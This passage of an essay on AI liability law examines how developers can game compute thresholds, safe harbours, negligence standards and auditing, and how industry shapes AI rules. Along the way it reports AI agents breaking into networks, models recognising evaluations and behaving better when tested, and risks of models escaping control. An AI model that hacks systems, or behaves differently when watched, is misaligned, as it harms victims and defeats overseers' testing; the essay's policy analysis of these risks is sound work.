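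In 2010 Congress put a version of this doctrine into the tax code. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. An anti-avoidance standard removes some of the certainty a rule provides, but mainly for people doing something unusual near the rule's boundary.

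### Getting round 10^26 operations

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's capability depends on how much computation went into training it. Developers now have several ways to raise capability without adding much to that total.

After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reasoning training to reward it for solving problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the two stages turn computation into capability at different rates. Reasoning training can take very little computation for the improvement it brings, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). California counts later training towards its threshold but counts every operation equally. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 10^25 for reasoning training would stay below the threshold, however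 much the reasoning training had improved the model.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's ability, but training it may take a small fraction of the computation, so it can fall below a compute threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A developer could still keep a distilled model outside the bill by spending less.

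A developer can also use more computation during inference, when the model is working on a task. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. If an agent used 10^19 operations on a difficult task, ten million such tasks would take 10^26 operations, which equals the threshold, but none of those operations would count toward it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes and found that all of them use training computation as the trigger and none attaches a duty to inference.

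| Method | How capability rises | What counts towards California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Rewards teach the model to solve harder problems | The operations, but not their greater effect |
| Distillation | A small model learns from a larger one's outputs | The small model's own training, and probably not the larger model's |
| Heavy inference | The model reasons for longer or makes more attempts | Nothing |

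Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that inference could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it. But he noted that many techniques reached plateaus that more computation could not overcome, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference might waste most of it. Research can raise those plateaus, however. By 2026, *The Inference Gap* by Caparelli Piochi described "threshold decoupling", in which models below the threshold can match frontier capability if they have enough inference.

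Some defenders of thresholds accept that regulators should combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. According to *Beyond Training*, the most technically detailed defence of the EU's thresholds covers only training and treats enforcement at inference as an open problem. A threshold can still identify the companies with the largest training budgets, but it is a poor guide to what any particular model can do.

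Ord suggested a two-part test that would cover any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any pre-trained with more than about 10^24 that was later trained to benefit from heavy inference. He conceded that this would be more complicated and leave fewer bright lines. Another response is to lower the threshold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. These limits leave a wide safety margin, but they would be a severe restriction to adopt merely to decide who pays for accidents.

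Computation is also hard to count. Companies don't always disclose, or even track, how much they used, and a developer near the threshold could stay under it by leaving out the operations that generated its training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for resolving such ambiguities. Standard accounting would stop developers from choosing the most convenient method, but a law that counts only training computation would still leave out inference.

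A Weisbach-style clause could cover any model that a developer kept below the threshold to avoid the law. But distillation has an ordinary commercial purpose, since small models are cheaper to run. A distilled model serves customers, whereas Evelyn Gregory's company did nothing except save tax. A capability test, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, would not depend on motive, but courts would then have to judge capability.

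The Institute's companion bill on catastrophic harm applies the threshold to the company instead of the individual model. A developer that has once trained above 10^26 operations can't avoid coverage by distilling its own model, but a rival that trains a small model on that developer's outputs can. A safe harbour creates the opposite incentive. Illinois SB 3444 would shield only developers above its computing thresholds, so a company just below them would have a reason to spend more on computing.

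### Documents written for a jury

A company games a factor test by preparing evidence, because the test sets no fixed limit to stay within. It can commission favourable tests, write policies in reassuring language and keep awkward discussions out of writing. Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for the last of these in his 2024 ruling on its search monopoly. He wrote that Google trained employees not to create damaging evidence and encouraged them to copy lawyers into emails so that it could claim legal privilege.

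State transparency laws give developers a similar reason to choose their words carefully. California penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a framework that promises little carries the least legal risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin said Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy, and that the framework did not bind the company on internal use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

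Amodei has a point, since a company that can be fined for missing any goal it announces will stop announcing goals. But the arrangement weakens the law, because a developer that promised a monitor only in its voluntary policy could leave it out without breaking California's statute.

A defendant can also choose its reasons afterwards. The developer might tell the jury that a monitor would have interrupted customers' work, even if nobody at the company had thought of this when it saved the $3 million. A company's early explanation can also change a lot, as Anthropic's did for its own incidents. Calvin lists a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, in which the company attributed the break-ins to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic may have believed this when it wrote the letter, but the explanation was also the one that best served its interests.

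Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges a federal agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so the agency can't defend the decision with reasons invented later. A liability statute could likewise let developers rely only on trade-offs they recorded before release. This would prevent some invented justifications, but lawyers would respond by recording every conceivable trade-off.

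Even an honest document may reveal little. In the *Raine* lawsuit, OpenAI cites a published scorecard as proof that GPT-4o passed its safety testing. A jury can't tell from a passing result whether the tests resembled Adam Raine's conversations with the model.

### Why liability discourages investigation

The most serious way to game the test is to avoid learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan describes incentives that any maker of a dangerous product faces. A company that tests thoroughly may find something that damages its reputation or invites scrutiny, and once it has found a danger, it has reasons not to investigate further or tell anyone. Lawsuits strengthen these incentives, because a record of the danger can help a victim prove causation. The record also shows that the company knew, which exposes it to punitive damages. The company could cite its testing as proof of care, but that would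 also give the victim evidence.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test for hazards or report them, which partly offsets the incentive to stay ignorant. AI developers have had no comparable regulator. State laws now require some disclosure, but developers still largely decide what to look for. They also employ most of the people who could discover dangers that nobody yet understands, such as how a model might evade human control. Ramakrishnan considers better information about these risks perhaps the most urgent need in AI governance, and liability can make developers less willing to produce it.

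Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability is at most a partial solution. A victim would no longer have to show what the company knew, but punitive damages would still depend on blame, as would many awards for pain and suffering in practice. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

Strict liability could also make evidence of causation more damaging to the company. His example is a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victim will struggle to prove which model it was, whereas the developer's own service might have kept logs. The difficulty of proving causation therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a developer that made this choice without good reason would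 also be more likely to be found careless. Strict liability lacks this deterrent because the developer pays for any harm that victims can trace to it, however carefully it acted.

The hospital case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose victims can trace half of all break-ins to the developer if it has no monitor, but 90% if it has one, because the monitor keeps logs. The table uses the hospital group's figures to give the yearly cost of the monitor plus expected damages. It assumes that a court always finds the developer careless without the monitor and careful with it.

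| | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every break-in traced | $10 million | $7 million |
| Strict liability, 50% or 90% traced | $5 million | $6.6 million |
| Negligence, 50% or 90% traced | $5 million | $3 million |

Strict liability gives the developer a reason to buy the monitor only if victims can reliably trace break-ins. If they cannot, the developer would save $1.6 million a year by going without it, even though the monitor prevents harm worth twice its cost. A negligence rule leads the developer to buy the monitor because a careful developer owes nothing, even when the logs identify its agent. This result depends on courts recognising care, and would differ under the erratic and lenient courts described earlier.

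### Making ignorance expensive

Under negligence law, a developer can be liable for a danger it didn't know about but should have. Under Wade's test for design defects, courts go further and assume that the manufacturer knew of the danger. Deliberate ignorance helps a developer most under a safe harbour that excludes only recklessness, such as SB 3444 or the RISE Act. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never ran the study would find it easier to keep its immunity than one that ran it, saw the 2.5% and did nothing.

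Courts can sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that cancelled a test after an engineer's warning might fit that description, but one that had never planned the test probably wouldn't.

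Another reply is to require records and penalise their absence. The Institute's product liability bill does this with a six-year record-keeping duty and an adverse inference when records are missing. This works well against a company that destroys evidence. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats and told the jury it could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023. Under the ordinary federal rule, a judge can give such an instruction about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A statutory inference that didn't require proof of intent would be stronger.

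The inference is much weaker when the evidence never existed. If the developer never measured how often its agents break into networks, it has no results to lose. The hospital group could argue that failing to test was careless, but it would still have to show what a test would have found and what the developer would then have done. A duty to run particular tests would fill this gap, as would a rule letting the jury assume that a missing test would have revealed the danger. The rule should also let the jury assume causation, since otherwise the developer could admit that it tested badly and still win.

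Ramakrishnan suggests other statutory penalties. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the incident or did not employ competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to employ such investigators. They could also be liable if the company skipped a precaution that a comparable developer took and that might have prevented the disaster.

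These measures would make ignorance more expensive, but the first two depend on the victim winning. A company that expects few victims to trace their losses would expect to pay the extra damages only rarely. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, which is one reason he also wants regulation.

### Models that recognise the test

If the law relies on evaluations, a developer may pass them with an unsafe model without trying to cheat. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that one 2026 model recognised tests more often than its predecessor but disclosed this less often. Volkswagen's cars emitted less in the laboratory than on the road because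 engineers designed them to. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would produce a similar gap without anyone having designed it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, show that a model is safe or that training taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove.

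This weakens any safe harbour a developer earns by passing tests. Its effect on negligence is more complicated. A developer could honestly say that it relied on good results, but the hospital group could reply that everyone in the field knew such results might be misleading. Courts could give more weight to behaviour in ordinary use, as West Virginia University's researchers did with cars. That would require logs of what agents did after release, which the developer in the hospital case didn't keep.

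### What outsiders can learn from a safety report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It also listed ways the argument might fail, including that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than the company believed. That list would help a lawyer suing Anthropic, which is some evidence that the company didn't write the report only to persuade a jury.

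Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

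A developer can therefore reach the right conclusion for reasons that won't hold for its next model. In court, the report would support a claim that Anthropic had considered the danger, but it would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public version. A plaintiff with only the public version would see a stronger safety case than the internal document supported, and could get the internal one only through discovery.

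Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing and their conclusions didn't change. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting arguments weak.

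Closer access helped the reviewers more than the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered.

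METR used the same access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is a serious problem for laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks, because the developer writes the threshold, can revise it and makes the first judgment about whether a model has crossed it. The August report listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

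### Where gaming moves under strict liability

Under strict liability, most of these documents would not help a developer defend itself. A developer that bought the $500,000 monitor would spend $9.3 million a year on the monitor and damages, compared with $7 million if it bought the real one, so it would have no reason to buy a monitor that only passes the test. This is the strongest argument for strict liability as a response to gaming, but it assumes that victims can identify the developer and collect what it owes.

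A company can put dangerous work in a subsidiary with too few assets to pay damages, which makes the subsidiary judgment-proof. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), found that small companies had multiplied in hazardous industries as liability grew, and attributed much of this to firms trying to avoid claims. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc products into a new subsidiary that promptly filed for bankruptcy. The Third Circuit ordered the bankruptcy dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary, with funding from its parent, wasn't in financial distress.

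Frontier developers could divide their work in the same way. One company might train a model and another release it. Under the Institute's catastrophic harm bill, the training company would remain liable, but it might own very little. California partly addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue when it decides whether a developer is large. A liability statute could go further and make affiliates pay one another's judgments.

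Insolvency also affects behaviour after an accident. Ramakrishnan notes that if a developer has already caused more damage than it can pay for, it may take bigger risks before the trial in the hope of earning enough to survive. He calls this a "gamble for resurrection", and in AI it could mean racing even faster.

Contracts can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign them, such as the hospital group, but they can determine who ultimately pays. A developer might require customers to supervise its agents and reimburse it for any claim, unless the law forbids such clauses. It could also make a testing partner responsible for cutting off a model's internet access, then point to that contract if the model escapes. Under strict liability, the developer couldn't defend itself by using its partner's mistake to show that it had been careful, but it could still argue that the partner's conduct,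 or a customer's instruction, was the proximate cause.

Causation would then be the main dispute, and Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would still let fault influence how they decide it. They might quietly require less proof of causation from victims with strong evidence of carelessness, as they do in negligence cases, or dismiss more claims because they had no finding of fault to rely on.

### Which kinds of gaming are visible

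Anyone who reads the documents can detect some kinds of gaming. A weak promise appears in the published framework, and a subsidiary appears in company filings, although finding out what it owns may take a lawsuit. It is harder to detect that a developer has trained its model or monitor to pass a test. Exposing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests took independent measurements on real roads, and an AI model's behaviour varies far more than a car's exhaust. A developer's decision not to commission a study leaves no trace unless an employee reports it.

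| Regime | Gaming it invites | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Distillation, reasoning training and heavy inference | Outsiders can test capability, but need company records to count operations |
| Fixed compliance duties | Weak promises, and systems prepared for the prescribed test | Weak promises are public, while prepared systems show up only in independent tests or accidents |
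| Safe harbour with a recklessness exception | Avoiding knowledge of risks | Almost invisible without an employee's account |
| Multi-factor standard | Documents written for a jury, reasons chosen afterwards and avoiding knowledge | Discovery can expose the first two, unless the case settles early |
| Strict liability | Thinly funded subsidiaries, untraceable releases and disputes over causation | Subsidiaries are visible, but victims may never identify an untraceable model |

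The tax code's higher penalty for undisclosed avoidance would be worth copying, because it gives a company a reason to disclose what it is doing. A developer that disclosed a distilled model just below the threshold would face ordinary liability for it, while one that concealed the model would owe double damages. Legislators would learn where developers were avoiding the rule and could change it. The penalty would do little about deliberate ignorance, because a developer can't disclose a danger it never looked for. The law would have to address that by requiring safety tests or protecting the employees who know why they weren't done.

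## Who ends up writing the standard?

A developer that dislikes a legal test can game it. It can also try to change what the test says or how officials enforce it, a problem known as regulatory capture.

### Stigler's theory and its critics

The classic theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually seek out regulation and that governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. Regulation can keep out competitors or hold back substitutes, and firms offer votes, campaign money and jobs in return. The public may lose more than the industry gains, but each person loses too little to organise. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less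 with trucks.

The hospital case has a similar imbalance. On the hospital group's figures, full immunity would save a developer without the monitor up to $10 million a year. If the victim could be any one of 1,000 hospital groups, that immunity would cost each an average of $10,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much lobbying. American hospitals might fight anyway because they have a powerful trade association, but people harmed by a chatbot have no comparable group.

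Stigler's theory has trouble explaining laws that industries opposed. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most established firms in both industries preferred the old system. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected that people diagnose capture too easily. They want evidence of what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. They also point out that captured regulation is often too weak, whereas Stigler was mostly concerned with regulation that keeps competitors out. Weak regulation is the more common worry about AI.

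### Drafting, expertise, staffing and funding

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 control of information. The interviews gathered informed opinions about how regulatory capture could happen but did not measure how much has happened.

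Companies can influence a standard most directly by drafting it. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations were reflected in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on derivatives. AI companies have drafted more openly. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint would not let an outside evaluator block a model's release, while Anthropic's proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments.

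Expertise matters because officials often can't check a technical claim without the industry's help. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies.

The jobs officials hope to get can influence their decisions. The Food and Drug Administration official who oversaw the approval of the opioid OxyContin later went to work for its maker, Purdue Pharma. Clients also pay lobbyists for access to officials. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. But hoping for a private job doesn't always make officials lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities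 and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued tougher enforcement, perhaps to show their skill.

The last channel is money. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* cites a *New York Times* count in which Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, was the biggest donor in the 2026 midterm elections, at $115.5 million. It adds that a quarter of federal lobbyists now work at least partly on AI. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a political fund that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

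### One legislature or many juries

A written rule or safe harbour gives lobbyists a single text to change. If a committee deletes monitoring from a list of required precautions, the deletion applies to every future case. The duty of reasonable care has no such list, so a company would have to persuade one jury after another in fifty states. Companies also can't influence jurors with the prospect of a later job, because jurors serve for only one trial.

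Judges are less insulated, since many states elect them. While the coal company Massey appealed a $50 million verdict in West Virginia, its chief executive spent about $3 million helping to elect a new justice to the state's highest court. The justice then voted for Massey. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that he should have stood aside. An industry that fears juries can also return to the legislature. In 2005, after American cities had sued gun makers, Congress shielded the industry from most such suits.

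Companies can influence a liability standard more slowly, by supplying the evidence courts use to decide what it requires. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts rarely treat a technical standard as conclusive, but that arguments about standards often depend on expert testimony. AI standards are appearing unusually early, before there is much experience of accidents, so they may reflect what was convenient more than what has worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that the leading developers support, lists identifying best practices and supporting standards as its top priority.

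Few others could do that work. But in the hospital case, a jury might learn what a careful developer does from a document that developers wrote, explained by a witness whom one of them had trained or funded. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that, among computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Such funding leaves the hospital group with fewer experts who have no ties to the industry, though it doesn't make the professors biased.

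Industry custom raises the same problem, because only a handful of firms develop frontier AI. Even under *Hooper*, a plaintiff's case is much easier if at least one firm has taken the precaution the defendant omitted, and rivalry makes that more likely. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months. The antitrust waiver that Amodei sought for safety discussions could help companies agree on better precautions, but if drawn too widely it could also help them settle on a weaker common practice.

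Custom can also become statute. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report covering laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Capture would produce that pattern, but so would legislators copying the only practices that anyone had tried and making them binding so that companies couldn't quietly drop them. Carpenter and Moss's test can't separate the two explanations until people agree on what the public interest required, and they don't agree on that for AI safety.

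### Who backed the Illinois shield

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from most liability for the largest disasters, is the clearest recent case of a company backing an exemption for its own industry. Its sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported OpenAI's support in April. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

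Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the company's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil thought it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved.

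In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state law with emerging national standards, and had said nothing about the shield. Her account is consistent with the April statement, which didn't mention liability. But SB 3444 required safety documents only as a condition of the shield and had no penalty for failing to publish them, so without the shield the bill would have done very little.

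The shield never left committee. Both companies instead supported SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and the House 110 to 0, according to Capitol News Illinois. The bill includes the independent audits that New York had removed from its own law after industry opposition. So a leading developer's attempt to get a favourable rule failed within a few months, after a rival and several academics publicly criticised the proposal.

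Victims didn't gain much either. SB 315 began as SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported. As Munis describes it, SB 3261 would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. The frontier law contains neither that liability nor OpenAI's shield, though SB 315 was one of eight related bills, so legislators may have meant to deal with children elsewhere.

In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its own models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also promotes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Matching laws are convenient for a company that releases the same model everywhere, but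 they also give whoever influences the first few states influence over the rest.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

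This trigger governs when officials may stop a model, not who pays for harm, though its figures resemble those in the liability bills. The numbers match California's, which define the risks a company must write about. They are much more demanding as a condition for blocking a model, mainly because of the word "imminent". A 0.01% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would easily pass the size test, but few judges would call it imminent.

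The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make such orders harder to get than under existing law.

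An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the "sensible policies" proposed in the company's June framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) only partly supports that claim.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, as reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, and perhaps licences | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
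| Who pays evaluators | Government or pooled funding among the options, and perhaps random assignment | The developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the trigger |
| Who orders the block | An agency or a court, as alternatives | A federal court |
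| Later changes | Yearly review, possibly with wider rulemaking | The department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State law | Displaced only by a strong federal regime, and common-law claims survive | Displaces state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and bars state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The framework itself suggests a court order as one way to prevent officials from overreaching. Anthropic had practical reasons to want one, since the Trump administration had effectively restricted the deployment of its Mythos-class models in June. Hashim accepts that the company was protecting itself from a capricious executive branch, and he praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment. The self-certified evaluators and the broad displacement of state law are harder to reconcile with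 what the company published in June.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Public scrutiny drew this response within days, but only because somebody leaked the draft.

The framework also says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Press accounts of the draft mention no such protection, so the hospital group could presumably still sue for its $400 million. But tort plaintiffs sometimes also ask a court to order a halt to a dangerous activity, and the draft would limit such orders.

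### What lawsuits have brought to light

Defenders of liability often cite tobacco, where the courts exposed the industry's records while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over it. Minnesota sued the cigarette companies in 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages of documents, many of which showed what the companies had known about nicotine and disease. The 1998 settlement made the collection public. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes during those years, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that Congress had not given it that power, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

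Opioid litigation led to the release of records that the government had kept private. Cities and counties suing the industry obtained a Drug Enforcement Administration database that tracked pills from manufacturer to pharmacy, and newspapers went to court to make it public. The data, published in 2019, traced 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills distributed over seven years.

AI suits could work the same way, but both examples show how late litigation can come. Minnesota sued thirty years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report linked smoking to lung cancer.

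### Repeat players, sealed files and arbitration

Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* explains how companies can shape judge-made law without lobbying. A company that faces the same kind of lawsuit again and again, a "repeat player", can settle the cases it might lose on appeal and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. An injured person usually sues once and cares about the money. The published decisions then favour the repeat player, even if every judge is impartial. An AI developer could settle with the hospital group, which has good logs, and take a weaker claim to the state's highest court. Specialist plaintiffs' lawyers and state attorneys general are repeat players too, which reduces the advantage.

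Settlements can also keep evidence from the public. Kentucky settled with Purdue in 2015 for $24 million and agreed to destroy its copies of the company's documents. A deposition of Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue, stayed sealed until the news site STAT won its release in 2019. Reuters reported that year that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of 115 large product liability litigations. A legislature that values lawsuits for the information they disclose would have to restrict sealing orders, which might lead to somewhat fewer settlements.

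Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. Arbitrators usually work in private and set no precedent, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court let companies use these clauses to stop customers from bringing class actions. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause, with a chance to opt out. Such a clause wouldn't bind the hospital group, but a hospital that used the agent as a customer might have to arbitrate.

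### Paying the verifier

Independent verifiers could spare legislators from writing technical rules and juries from judging them, but someone has to pay the verifiers. Illinois requires developers to retain their own auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

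Credit rating agencies are the usual warning against letting companies pay the firms that assess them. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. The gap closed when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too and raised its ratings. Regulators also wrote ratings into financial rules, so issuers had to buy them. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

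Making verifiers liable would help only if their share of the losses were large enough. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from the developer and would lose the client by insisting on the $3 million monitor. On the hospital group's figures, leaving the monitor out adds $6 million a year to expected losses. An auditor liable for 20% of that would expect to pay $1.2 million a year, less than the profit it would lose, so it would keep quiet. It would have a financial reason to insist only if it were liable for more than a third. A third of a single $400 million loss is about $133 million, which would bankrupt most small auditing firms.

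Changing who chooses and pays the auditor looks more promising. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding and random assignment, but the draft it later circulated left out this system. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, though, and rechecking works only where a second auditor can repeat the test.

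### Reducing the reward for capture

Legislators can also reduce what developers gain by capturing a rule. A developer has much less reason to lobby over a list of required precautions if compliance counts only as evidence than if it brings full immunity.

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the law have to lobby for renewal. A federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did nothing, which suited gun makers. If a liability shield has a sunset clause, the industry it protects has to do the lobbying, but industries can manage that. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear operators' liability, initially for ten years, to help a new industry get established. Congress has renewed the limit repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

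A private right of action lets victims enforce a law when officials won't. Illinois and Texas, which both restrict companies' collection of fingerprints and face scans, offer a rough comparison. Illinois lets individuals sue, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, and the state brought its first case in 2022, more than a decade after the law took effect. Meta, Facebook's parent, settled that case for $1.4 billion, a larger recovery than in Illinois but one that depended on an attorney general being willing to sue.

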